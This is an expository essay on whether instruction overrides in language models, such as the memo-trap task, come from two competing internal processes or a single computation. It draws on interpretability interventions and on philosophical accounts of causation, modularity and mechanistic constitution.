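# When a neural network contains two distinct processes: causal abstraction, interventions and conflict in language models

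## The question: two competing processes or one computation?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and then usually trained further to follow instructions. Most of the time, a likely continuation is also the one the user wants. An instruction override occurs when the prompt explicitly asks for something else but the model gives the strongly trained response anyway. Researchers often explain overrides by saying that two processes inside the network competed and the wrong one won. This may be a figure of speech, or it may be a claim about the network's causal structure, which researchers could test by changing parts of the network. The most developed tests of this kind rely on causal abstraction, a relation in which a simpler causal model correctly predicts the effects of corresponding interventions on a more detailed system.

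### The memo trap

The standard example comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu entered a task called Memo Trap, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow", which usually ends in "fonder". The task has 936 such items, and people who checked a sample of them agreed with the intended answer every time. The scoring compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the two endings, so chance accuracy is 50%. In most model families, accuracy fell steadily with size. GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

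The decline can partly reverse at larger scale. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Google's PaLM models had accuracies of 54.6, 33.5, 31.0 and 40.2% at 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports memo-trap trends for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved as their reasoning grew longer, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse once it used any extended reasoning. The task is still used to benchmark smaller open models, for example in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026).

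Related tests suggest that newer models still have this weakness. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 100 Italian proverbs. Each question gave the beginning of a proverb, four invented endings and a fifth option, "none of the other answers", which was always correct. o3 chose it 86% of the time, compared with 98% accuracy when the true ending was also listed. Llama 4 Maverick dropped from 75% to 6%, although it could complete 88% of the proverbs unaided. The test only resembles the memo trap, because the models could not choose the familiar ending itself. In most of its errors, o3 chose a literal synonym of that ending. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) covers a wider range of instructions that conflict with training conventions, such as a request for code without comments or for a deliberately wrong answer. On its English questions, o3 scored 75.66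 and GPT-5 scored 73.72, both at high reasoning effort, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which does not reason before answering, scored 30.43.

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested what models do when an instruction conflicts with a pattern in the conversation. They told each model to give a fixed answer to every question, then inserted up to 50 earlier turns in which the assistant had given a different answer. Average compliance with the instruction ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 49%. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's compliance from 17% to about 65%. The competing response here comes from the prompt and not from training, so these cases are not strictly instruction overrides, but they can be described as competition in the same way.

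There are two ways to describe what happened inside a network that wrote "fonder". In the two-process description, one sub-process favoured the familiar ending, another favoured the instructed ending, and the first outweighed the second. A sub-process here is a causal path inside the network with its own inputs and intermediate variables, up to the point where it meets other paths. In the single-computation description, the network mapped the whole prompt, instruction and half-finished saying together, to one set of probabilities over next words, and "fonder" received the highest probability.

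Rana (2026) fully endorses the two-process description in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. Rana told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct not to give the obvious one-word answer to a prompt (such as "beans" after "Spill the") and attributes its failures to competition between a "semantic pressure" towards the word and a "constraint pressure" away from it. McKenzie and colleagues more cautiously suggest that a model has two sources of information, its training text and the prompt, and that a prompt can put these in conflict. But two sources of information don't imply two processes, since a single operation such as subtraction can take two inputs.

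A model that favours "fonder" might instead be starting a longer sentence that does end in "heavy". McKenzie and colleagues mention this as a limitation of the task, and propose putting a full stop after each option to rule it out. Without some such precaution, an apparent override may not be one, in which case there would be nothing for either description to explain.

### What the network computes

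A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block (MLP), which transforms the vector at one position by itself. Lou and colleagues write the step for position $i$ at layer $l$ as

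$$\tilde h_i^{\,l} = h_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(h_{1:i}^{\,l}), \qquad h_i^{\,l+1} = \tilde h_i^{\,l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(\tilde h_i^{\,l}).$$

The plus signs mean that each block adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total at a position, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream. Attention blocks consist of attention heads, small units that each compute how much weight to put on every position so far and copy information accordingly. These heads allow an instruction about "heavy" to affect what the network computes many tokens later, at the word "grow".

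An activation is a number or vector that the network computes while running on a particular prompt. Activations differ from prompt to prompt, whereas the weights, which are set during training, stay the same. A quantity that interests a researcher may lie along a direction rather than in a single entry of a vector. A direction is a fixed vector $v$ such that how far the activation extends along $v$ gives the quantity. Several directions span a subspace. Researchers can also push an activation $h$ along a direction by replacing it with $h + \alpha v$. Lou and colleagues obtained such a direction by comparing average activations on a plain question ("What is the capital of France?") with those on the same question after a false statement ("The capital of France is Lyon"). Answers from training became more frequent when they pushed activations one way along this direction, and answers from the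 prompt did when they pushed the other way.

After the last layer the network computes one score, called a logit, for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z_w$ into probabilities:

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

This is the next-token distribution. Everything up to this point is deterministic, and chance enters only if the surrounding program then draws a token at random.

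### A causal model with every variable in reach

A causal model is a set of variables in which each variable, except the inputs, has a function that computes its value from its parents, the variables that feed directly into it. The inputs take their values from outside the model. An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it, while the rest of the system runs as before. Interventions provide a test of causation that does not depend on correlation. In Judea Pearl's notation, $M_{Y \leftarrow y}$ is the model $M$ with the variable $Y$ held at the value $y$. On the view philosophers call interventionism, as Millière and Buckner (2024) state it in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if and only if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$, or its probabilities, with all other variables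 held fixed.

A trained network exactly satisfies the definition of a causal model. Its activations are the variables, and the arithmetic operations in each layer are the functions. A programmer can stop the run after the twelfth layer, overwrite one activation and then run the remaining layers. Nobody can intervene on a brain nearly as precisely. The Stanford AI Lab's post on causal abstraction describes deep learning models as closed, deterministic systems whose causal relationships can all be inspected.

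Causal questions about a network remain because a causal model with a variable for every activation is correct but nearly useless to a person who wants to know why the network wrote "fonder". An explanation needs a coarser model with a handful of variables, which the analyst has to choose. They could be individual neurons, attention heads, whole layers, or directions that cut across all of these. A decomposition is a proposal about how to divide the network into such variables, and "two processes competed" is one example.

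### Why output cannot decide

Suppose that two numbers summarise everything relevant about a memo-trap prompt. Let $s$ be the familiarity of the saying and $c$ the strength of the instruction, each a whole number from 0 to 3. Consider two small procedures that choose an ending.

The two-variable procedure computes one support score for the familiar ending, $F = 2s$, and another for the instructed ending, $N = 3c$. It outputs the familiar ending if $F > N$ and the instructed ending otherwise.

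The single-variable procedure computes $D = 2s - 3c$. It outputs the familiar ending if $D > 0$ and the instructed one otherwise.

| Familiarity $s$ | Force $c$ | Two-variable procedure | Single-variable procedure | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $F = 6$, $N = 3$ | $D = 3$ | familiar |
| 3 | 2 | $F = 6$, $N = 6$ | $D = 0$ | instructed |
| 1 | 0 | $F = 2$, $N = 0$ | $D = 2$ | familiar |
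| 1 | 1 | $F = 2$, $N = 3$ | $D = -1$ | instructed |

The two procedures give the same output on all sixteen possible inputs, because $2s > 3c$ holds exactly when $2s - 3c > 0$. No prompt could therefore distinguish them. Error rates, and the way errors grow with familiarity, couldn't distinguish them either, because both are calculated from outputs. A sixteen-entry lookup table with no intermediate variables would also produce the same outputs.

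Intervening on the variables distinguishes the two procedures. In the two-variable procedure, one can set $N$ to 0 and leave $F$ at 6. The single-variable procedure has no equivalent operation because $D$ is the only variable to set. Interchange interventions apply the same idea to real networks by replacing part of a network's internal state on one input with the state that part takes on another input.

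The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers without error. It might add the first two and then the third, or start with the last two, and its answers would be the same either way. In discussing benchmarks, Millière and Buckner argue more generally that a mapping from inputs to outputs is insufficient evidence about the mechanism in between.

Rana's behavioural results show how easily one can forget this. Across 40,000 sampled answers, the model used the forbidden word 5% of the time when the word had been unlikely to begin with and 44% of the time when it had been very likely. With $P_0$ for the word's probability in the absence of the prohibition, the fitted curve puts the log-odds of a violation at

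$$-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0.$$

The formula for the curve is one sum, and it describes a system that computes a single score just as well as it describes a contest between two processes. If it is a contest, it is natural to read the negative constant as the pressure of the instruction and the other term as the pressure of the familiar word. However, $P_0$ comes from a separate run on a different prompt, so it is not a variable inside the run that it predicts. Rana also looks inside the network, which provides a different kind of evidence from the curve.

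Each description has a reading that makes it trivially true, and these readings don't settle the question. Every language model computes one logit for "fonder" and another for "heavy", and the larger logit gets the larger probability. If that were enough for two competing processes, all the tokens in the vocabulary would compete on every prompt, including prompts where nobody would speak of conflict. Every network also maps its whole prompt to one distribution, so the single-computation description, read this way, is compatible with any internal structure, including two sub-processes. Using it as an objection to the two-process description would be an instance of what Millière and Buckner call the Re-description Fallacy, which is to restate what a model does in terms of next-token prediction or matrix multiplication and take this to settle a question about its causal mechanisms.

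A two-process model therefore has to outperform a more specific alternative, a single-process model of the same behaviour with one decision variable instead of two competing ones. In the toy case, this alternative is the procedure that computes $D$.

### Literal or imposed

Taken literally, the two-process description means that something in the network plays the role of $F$ and something else plays the role of $N$. These could be groups of attention heads or directions in the residual stream, and they need not be compact or easy to find. But each must have its own causes, and when a researcher sets one of them, the network must respond as the two-variable procedure would, even if no ordinary prompt would produce that combination of values. Whether a network meets these conditions does not depend on who is describing it. Conflict is a further condition, since two sub-processes can also agree.

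The analyst imposes the division if the description fits the network's behaviour but nothing inside the network corresponds to the description's parts. For example, if a network works like the single-variable procedure and has computed $D = 3$, an analyst who knows the prompt can report that a familiar force of 6 overcame an instructed force of 3. Similar descriptions would predict the output correctly on every prompt, but no variable between the inputs and the output had the value 6. A description with forces of 10 and 7 would predict the same output.

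This worry has some empirical support. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found that half of the attention heads ranked as the strongest promoters of information from the prompt had the opposite effect when the conflicting passage was longer and more coherent. If a head's label changes with the prompt, the label is unlikely to identify a lasting part of the network. Lou and colleagues found that steering along one direction moves answers both ways. This is weaker evidence for a single decision variable than it may appear, because adding to $F$ while subtracting from $N$ would also move answers both ways along one direction. The result is therefore expected under either procedure.

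The difference matters in practice. An engineer who takes the two-process description literally will expect to be able to switch off the familiar sub-process without changing the support for the instructed ending. If the network has only $D$, this will fail, because setting $D$ to any value overwrites the contributions of both the instruction and the saying.

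## When two variables are distinct: independent fixability and modularity

### Four conditions on an intervention

To switch off one sub-process and leave another alone, a researcher has to intervene on the first, and many changes to a network don't qualify as interventions. The most widely discussed definition of an intervention, from the philosopher James Woodward, involves a candidate cause $X$, a candidate effect $Y$ and an outside factor $I$ that sets $X$. Baetu quotes its four conditions in full in *How interventionist accounts of causation work in experimental practice*. As an example in a network, let $X$ be $F$, the support for the familiar ending, and let $Y$ be the probability of "fonder". We assume that the network stores $F$ after layer 12, as the component of an activation $h$ along a unit vector $v$.

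1. *$I$ causes $X$.* A command that overwrites the component along $v$ meets this condition. Switching off an attention head that writes nothing along $v$ does not, so whatever then happens to "fonder" is no evidence about $F$.
2. *$I$ acts as a switch for the other causes of $X$.* At certain values of $I$, $X$ depends on $I$ alone. If the command writes 6, then $F$ is 6 whatever the earlier layers computed. Steering of the kind Lou and colleagues used fails this condition. Adding $\alpha v$ makes the component $v \cdot h + \alpha$, which still varies with the prompt. Causal modellers call this a soft intervention, and it can still show that $F$ matters.
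3. *Every causal path from $I$ to $Y$ goes through $X$.* A researcher who copies in the whole layer-12 vector from another prompt changes $F$ along with everything else in that vector, perhaps including the support for the instructed ending. Deleting the instruction from the prompt has the same defect.
4. *$I$ is statistically independent of any other cause of $Y$ that does not work through $X$.* Suppose a researcher raises $F$ only on prompts with the best-known sayings. Those sayings may also affect the output by other routes, and the results would mix the two influences. Choosing the values at random across prompts removes the correlation.

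Baetu objects that the test for a direct cause requires holding all other variables fixed, which is rarely practical in biology and medicine. Patients change between measurements, so before-and-after comparisons suit only stable conditions such as chronic pain. The objection has little force for a neural network, because a researcher can repeat a run exactly except for one change.

### Independent fixability

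Sometimes nobody could hold one variable fixed while changing another, however good their equipment. David Lewis's example was that saying "hello" does not cause saying it loudly, because the two are not distinct enough to be cause and effect. Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, turns this idea of distinctness into a test, independent fixability. Let the variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$ have the ranges of values $R_1, \dots, R_n$. They are independently fixable if and only if separate interventions could produce every combination

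$$(x_1, \dots, x_n) \in R_1 \times \dots \times R_n.$$

"Could" here excludes only combinations that are impossible because of logic, mathematics, meaning or the structure of the state space. A combination that causal laws would normally prevent still counts as possible. If one variable represents whether a person says "hello" and another represents whether they say it loudly, the variables fail the test, because a person cannot say a loud "hello" without saying "hello". The position and momentum of a particle pass the test, although some philosophers see a logical connection between them.

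Some pairs of variables that describe a whole and its parts pass the test, and others fail. Ion channels are parts of a nerve cell's membrane, and the voltage across the whole membrane affects how well they conduct. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley held this voltage at chosen levels with a device called a voltage clamp and observed how the channels responded. Molecular interventions can also alter the channel currents while the clamp holds the voltage steady. The voltage and the conductances are therefore distinct variables, even though one belongs to the whole and the other to its parts. These results count against some philosophers' objection that a whole cannot act on its own parts. A gas's temperature is not distinct from the full list of its molecules' positions and momenta, because the list determines the temperature. The molecular state realises the temperature, meaning that the gas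 has that temperature in virtue of being in that lower-level state.

In a network, some pairs of variables are independently fixable and others are not. Suppose that $F = v \cdot h$ and that the support for the instructed ending is $N = u \cdot h$, where $u$ is another direction. $F$ and $h$ are not independently fixable, because setting $h$ determines $F$. $F$ and $N$ are independently fixable as long as neither $u$ nor $v$ is a multiple of the other.

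Whether $F$, $N$ and their difference $D = F - N$ pass the test together depends on what $D$ refers to. If $D$ is only the analyst's name for the difference, the equation is a definition, and the three variables fail because setting $F$ to 6 and $N$ to 3 makes $D$ equal to 3. If a later layer computes the difference and stores it separately, the equation describes a causal step, and a researcher can overwrite $D$ with $-2$ while leaving $F$ at 6 and $N$ at 3.

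### The exclusion argument

Woodward has used independent fixability to answer an argument that interventionism rules out higher-level causes altogether. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, states the argument for mental properties and the brain states that realise them. It applies equally to $F$ and the activations that realise it:

- $F$ cannot change unless the activations change.
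- The activations cause the output by a path that does not pass through $F$.
- By the fourth condition, an intervention on $F$ must therefore be independent of the activations.
- No such intervention is possible, so $F$ causes nothing.

Leaving the activations out of the model doesn't help, because Woodward's original definition of an intervention applies even when the model omits them. If the argument is sound, no two-process description of a network is literally true, since $F$ and $N$ would have no effects of their own.

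Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments hold the wrong variables fixed. It is impossible to change $F$ while holding the activations fixed, so failing to do so is not evidence against $F$ as a cause. He also adds exceptions to the third and fourth conditions, which allow an intervention on a variable to change its realisers too. Baetu considers this too permissive because a test that cannot separate two explanations is inconclusive, whatever the reason.

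Blanchard's *The causal efficacy of composites* (2023) gives a case where the exceptions yield the wrong answer. A court convicts only if all three of its judges vote to convict. Voting to convict makes the first judge nervous even if she doesn't know the verdict, so her nervousness is caused by her vote and not by the verdict. But the revised definition allows changing the verdict by changing her vote, so the verdict wrongly counts as a cause. Some interventionists instead forbid putting a variable and its realisers in the same model. Blanchard replies that the first judge's vote still produces the misleading result when it is left out of the model.

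A network could have the same structure. Suppose that $F$ is the combined output of three attention heads, one of which also makes a closing quotation mark more likely. A researcher who changes $F$ through that head will also change the probability of the quotation mark, and may attribute that effect to the whole sub-process, although only one head caused it.

Woodward's account of downward causation handles this case by also requiring each value of a higher-level variable to have the same effect, or the same probabilities of effects, across all or almost all of its realisers. A verdict of "not guilty" fails this requirement because seven combinations of votes produce it, and the first judge voted to convict and is nervous in only three of them. Researchers can test for the same requirement in a network by changing $F$ through one head, then through another, and checking whether the results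 agree.

The requirement does not deal with Blanchard's second version, in which a guilty verdict makes the judge even more nervous and her vote also influences the second judge. The verdict is now a real cause of her nervousness, but the requirement would exclude it because "not guilty" still has different effects depending on how she voted. No one can completely separate the two influences either, because a guilty verdict is impossible if she votes to acquit. Blanchard considers the problem open and suggests looking for a principled account of when an intervention on a whole may change its parts.

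### Modularity and the toaster

Independent fixability concerns the values of variables, while modularity concerns the functions that connect them. A causal model is modular if one mechanism can be changed or disabled without changing the others, so that when an intervention replaces one variable's function with a constant, the other functions still hold. Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, used modularity to defend the causal Markov condition, which states that a variable, given its direct causes, is statistically independent of everything except its own effects. They argue that anyone who thinks people can use causes to manipulate their effects must also accept the Markov condition. Some formal work includes modularity in the definition of a probabilistic causal model, and *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* proves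 that such a definition is equivalent to the usual one.

If every function can be replaced separately, each function is one mechanism. The two-variable procedure from the memo-trap example has three mechanisms: $F = 2s$, $N = 3c$, and the rule that compares $F$ and $N$. Replacing $N = 3c$ with $N = 0$ leaves the other two unchanged. The single-variable procedure has two mechanisms, $D = 2s - 3c$ and the rule that checks whether $D$ is positive.

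This count is easy to get wrong because parts of one function can look like separate mechanisms. If an engineer changes the 3 in $D = 2s - 3c$ to 0, the instruction no longer affects $D$, and the saying still contributes $2s$. Disabling a separate instruction mechanism would have the same effect on the output. So removing the instruction's influence while preserving the saying's does not by itself show that there are two mechanisms, since a single sum with two inputs would give the same result.

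Nancy Cartwright denies that causal systems are modular in general. The version of modularity she attacks in *Modularity* (Cartwright, 2001) requires each effect in a system to have its own cause, which can vary that effect across its full range whatever values the other effects take. Her counterexample is a toaster. Heat makes a sensor expand until it touches a trip plate, completing a circuit. An electromagnet then attracts a catch, which releases a lever. The lever moves forward, pushing the toast rack open and breaking the circuit.

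The lever's movement thus has two effects, and the rack should have another cause that the circuit does not share. Cartwright can find no such cause, because the rack is bolted to the lever and has to move exactly as the lever does while the toaster is working.

According to Cartwright, Daniel Hausman replies that the cause people name is seldom the complete cause. The lever could not move the rack without the bolts, so the bolts look like an additional cause specific to the rack. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of the design that makes the toaster obey these laws, not a cause operating within it. They also don't vary among correctly built toasters, so we can't learn about causes from their variation. She adds that if modularity held universally, nobody could build a bomb that can't be defused, which seems an odd thing for a theory of causation to imply.

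Nor does testing a cause require modularity, on her account. Suppose that raising $u$ by 1 raises $x$ by $b$, and that each unit of $x$ raises the outcome by $c$. If $u$ also raises the outcome by $r$ through other routes, the total change is

$$bc + r.$$

Knowing $b$ and $r$ is enough to calculate $c$, provided that $b$ is not zero. Modularity guarantees that some choice of $u$ makes $r = 0$, which is convenient but not essential. Medical trials face this problem when taking a pill improves recovery by making patients feel cared for. Researchers give the control group an inactive pill so that both groups feel cared for, rather than looking for a way to deliver the drug without that effect. Experiments that only vary the prompt face a similar problem, because a reworded instruction can affect the output through many routes.

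Cartwright developed her criticism in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition, and any link between the two* (2002). Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, accepted that her comments exposed gaps in their argument and reconstructed its central part, but did not try to answer all her objections to their view of causation and manipulation. They also questioned her claim that the Markov condition typically fails when a cause has by-products that occur by chance. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, calls their proof invalid and says that its premise is not really about manipulation. She takes the premise to mean only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test. The disagreement about chance by-products matters little for a language model, whose activations follow deterministically from the prompt. The toaster example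 is more relevant because it raises the question of which facts about a machine are causes and which are part of its design.

### Activations, weights and shared parts

A network in normal use is not modular in the sense Cartwright attacks, because the prompt determines every activation and generally can't be reworded to change only one. Cartwright also describes another sense of modularity, in which there could be a system with a different law for one effect and the same laws for all the others. She doubts that such systems always exist, but for a network they do, because overwriting the result of one operation replaces only that operation's law.

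Individual activations therefore pass both tests easily, so this is no evidence for two processes. A network that chose its ending by computing $D$ alone would still contain thousands of activations that a researcher could set separately. The two-process description requires that a researcher can set the variables $F$ and $N$ separately.

They can be, even if they share components. Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be the outputs of three attention heads, and suppose that

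$$F = a_1 + a_2, \qquad N = a_2 + a_3.$$

Overwriting $a_2$ alone changes both $F$ and $N$, but raising $a_2$ by 1 and lowering $a_3$ by 1 raises $F$ by 1 and leaves $N$ unchanged. If $N$ were equal to $2F$, no combination of changes could change one without changing the other. Being able to set $F$ and $N$ separately is still not enough to make them distinct variables, because an analyst can define such sums for any three heads. The rest of the network must also respond to $F$ as a unit, so that raising $F$ through $a_1$ has the same effect on the output as raising it through $a_2$ while lowering $a_3$ to keep $N$ fixed.

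Shared weights raise a different problem. A layer uses the same weights at every position in the text. Leaving aside the non-linear steps, one matrix $W$ may process a vector $x_1$ at the word "heavy" in the instruction and a vector $x_2$ at the word "grow" in the saying:

$$y_1 = W x_1, \qquad y_2 = W x_2.$$

If a researcher overwrites $y_1$ during a run, $y_2$ stays the same. The two equations therefore count as separate mechanisms under the interventionist criterion, even though they contain the same numbers. Changing $W$ will usually change both equations.

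Modularity holds whether or not the model includes the shared weights as variables. During a single run the weights are constant and, like the toaster's bolts in Cartwright's account, make the network obey the laws it does. During training they vary, so a model of training would include $W$ as a common cause of $y_1$ and $y_2$, but overwriting $y_1$ still wouldn't affect how $W$ and $x_2$ produce $y_2$. However, shared weights may undermine separate modifiability, which is psychologists' term for the possibility of altering one process permanently without altering the other.

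Two processes that share a weight matrix $W$ can sometimes still be changed separately by editing $W$. Suppose one computes $y_1 = W x_1$ and the other computes $y_2 = W x_2$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ point along different lines, there is a vector $p$ with $p \cdot x_1 = 1$ and $p \cdot x_2 = 0$. Replacing $W$ with $W + k p^{\top}$, for any vector $k$, then changes $y_1$ by exactly $k$ and leaves $y_2$ unchanged. A real network processes many vectors, so an edit like this separates two processes only to the extent that their inputs occupy different subspaces.

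Two processes can therefore compete on a particular prompt no matter how many weights they share. An engineer who wants to train away one process and keep the other needs to know much more about the weights.

### Choosing the variables

Both tests apply only after somebody has chosen the variables, and a different choice can change the result. In *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, McDonald discusses a case in which a lever sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and both tracks lead to the station. With a single variable for which track the train takes, the lever makes no difference to its arrival. With a separate variable for each track, a standard test for causes involves holding the left-hand track empty. The arrival then depends on whether the train is on the right, so pulling the lever counts as a cause. Separate variables are appropriate only if both tracks could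 be occupied at once, which depends on whether the analyst allows for a second train. The choice between $D$ and the pair $F$ and $N$ similarly depends on whether the supports for the two endings can both be high, or both low, at the same time.

Woodward argues that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis. He says the variables should be independently fixable, and people should be able to measure and manipulate them in practice. The relationships between them should remain stable when circumstances change, and the model should be sparse, with few causes for each effect. The attention heads whose effect reversed when Li and colleagues used longer and more coherent passages would do badly on stability.

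Interventions on a variable should also have unambiguous effects. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* gives the example of total cholesterol, which fails this criterion because it combines low-density and high-density cholesterol. The two are related to heart disease in different ways, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind goes up. A "total constraint signal" summed over many attention heads would have the same problem if some heads promoted the instructed ending and others suppressed it.

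Woodward suspects that a higher-level variable also needs a kind of coherence. Putting a gas in a heat bath, for example, affects its molecules in a coordinated way, whereas some mathematically definable quantities are so scattered that no large-scale procedure could set them. He admits he can't state this condition precisely, and it is hard to apply to networks because one line of code can set a direction even if it is spread over thousands of neurons.

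These criteria depend to a limited extent on the investigator's aims. Woodward accepts that prediction and causal explanation may call for different variables, and that two researchers may want to explain different features of the same system. But once they have chosen an aim, the variables that serve it depend on the system, not on their preferences. An analyst who only wants to predict when a language model will write "fonder" can use any quantity that predicts it well, including one measured in a separate run, as Rana did. Explaining the answer requires variables that, when manipulated, change the output as the causal model predicts.

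Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the 2003 version of Woodward's theory constrains the choice of variables too little to show that a high-level explanation is ever the best one. The criteria above add constraints, but they can conflict. In the memo-trap example, the model with $D$ has three causal arrows and the model with $F$ and $N$ has four, so sparseness favours $D$. But if the network responds to a change in $N$ alone, the sparser model omits a real causal relationship, and Woodward says such an omission can be a defect in the choice of variables.

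## Which components belong to which process

After choosing $F$ and $N$ as the variables for the memo trap, an engineer who wants to switch off the familiar sub-process still has to find out which attention heads and MLP blocks belong to it. Philosophers of biology have long discussed the same problem for organisms. When a worm backs away from a touch, some of its neurons are components of the mechanism that produces the movement, while others are only active at the same time.

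### Mutual manipulability

In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Carl Craver proposed that a part belongs to the mechanism for an activity if changing what the part does changes the activity, and changing the activity changes what the part does. He called this mutual manipulability, and based it on three kinds of experiment. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates them with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which reverses when tapped on the head. Experimenters can remove a touch neuron and see whether the worm still reverses, stimulate the neuron without a tap, or tap the head and record from the neuron.

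All three have counterparts in a network. Suppose the activity is the familiar sub-process producing a high value of $F$.

- *Disabling.* On a memo-trap prompt, a researcher overwrites a head's output with zeros and measures $F$.
- *Stimulating.* On a prompt with an obscure saying, the researcher gives the head the output it has on "Absence makes the heart grow" and measures $F$.
- *Recording.* The researcher replaces the obscure saying with the famous one and records the head's output.

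Recording a component's activity during a task is not enough to show that the component belongs to the process that performs the task. Blood flow rises in the brain during mental tasks, but Craver points out that preventing the rise would not prevent a person from doing the task, so blood flow is not part of the mechanism. An attention head could likewise respond strongly to famous sayings without affecting anything later in the network.

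### The fat-handed objection

Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that half of Craver's test is impossible to carry out if interventions must meet Woodward's conditions. Their reasoning resembles the exclusion argument. An activity cannot change unless one of its parts does, and a whole does not cause changes in its own parts. Anything that changes the activity must therefore change some part by a path that does not go through the activity, which Woodward's third condition rules out.

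When someone touches a mimosa, for example, cells in the plant lose potassium ions and then pressure, and the leaves fold. The touch is a common cause of the changes in the cells and the folding. It does not change the folding first and the cells afterwards. Philosophers call an intervention that works along two paths like this "fat-handed". Replacing the saying in a prompt is also fat-handed, because it changes the inputs to the heads, and the familiar sub-process changes only because the heads do.

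Woodward's later exceptions for variables and their realisers permit such interventions, but then the activity and its parts count as causes of each other, which contradicts the assumption that wholes and parts are not causally related. Baumgartner and Gebharter avoid this by requiring that some intervention on a cause change it before the effect changes. A common cause could still explain every correlation between the activity and the part, so they suggest that researchers look for further causes of the activity. If each of these also changes some part, the best explanation is that the activity consists of what those parts do.

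### Matched experiments and causal betweenness

Craver and colleagues agree that nobody can intervene on a whole to see the effect on its parts, but they deny that scientists try to. When scientists tap a worm's head, for example, they intervene on the start of a process. Craver and colleagues therefore describe an activity by its input and output, and count a part as a component if it lies causally between them, meaning that the input affects the part and the part affects the output.

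On their account, success in all three kinds of experiment is enough evidence for this, provided the part behaves similarly in each. For example, a worm's neuron might fire in bursts after a tap. If an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving that neuron steadily at 80 hertz, this doesn't show that the bursts make it turn. Similarly, in a network, multiplying a head's output by ten might produce "fonder" even if the output has no influence at its usual size.

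Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reject this reply. They object that it turns constitution into ordinary causation, and that a part can fail the experiments and still be a component. They also find "causally between" ambiguous. If it only means that the part is on a causal path from input to output, recording plus either of the other experiments would establish it, and the matching requirement would serve no purpose. If it means that the input's influence sometimes reaches the output through the part, even all three experiments together would not establish it.

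We can adapt their counterexample for this stronger meaning to a network that receives three kinds of prompt. Heads $a$ and $b$ each have the value 0 or 1, and $b$ always copies the input.

| Kind of prompt | Usual value of $a$ | The output is 1 when | Experiment that $a$ passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $a$ and $b$ are both 1 | disabling |
| B | 0 | $a$ is 1 | stimulating |
| C | same as the input | $b$ is 1 | recording |

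Head $a$ passes every experiment, with matching values, but never carries the input's influence to the output. It varies with the input only on prompts of kind C, where the output does not depend on the head. Baumgartner and Casini recommend instead keeping the circumstances fixed, holding the other path at the value it would have had anyway, and changing the input. This is easy in a network because a researcher can rerun the same prompt. The counterexample is a good reason not to combine the result of disabling a head on one set of prompts with a recording of it from another.

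### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini defend a theory that makes fat-handedness the defining feature of components. On their No De-Coupling theory, a part is a component of an activity if it belongs to a set of parts that meets four conditions:

- The members are located within the activity in space and time.
- Every cause of the activity in the model is also a cause of at least one member.
- The set has no redundant members.
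- The link between the activity and the set survives however many further causes researchers add to the model.

Woodward objects to calling these causes "common causes", because he thinks the effects of a common cause should be independently fixable. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the label doesn't matter as long as the two paths are different.

No finite number of experiments can prove the last condition. However, Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020) argue in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* that one experiment can sometimes identify a component. They assume that every change in the activity requires a change in some component. So if an intervention directly changes only one part, and the activity changes at the same moment, that part must be a component.

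The theories agree on one of Craver and colleagues' examples and disagree on another. Either of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one may have no visible effect. Both theories count both kidneys as components, although the disabling experiment would miss them. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Craver and colleagues count it as a component even though pedalling does not change it. Baumgartner and Casini do not. They argue that if everything that merely makes an activity possible were a component, gravity would be a component of cycling.

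If $F$ is the combined output of several heads, the theories have these consequences for a network:

| Part | Causal betweenness | No De-Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| A head whose output contributes to $F$ | component | component |
| An earlier MLP block that supplies those heads | component | cause of $F$, not a component |
| Two heads that can each compensate for the other | both components | both components |
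| Weights that stay constant during a run | component, like the bracket | not a component |

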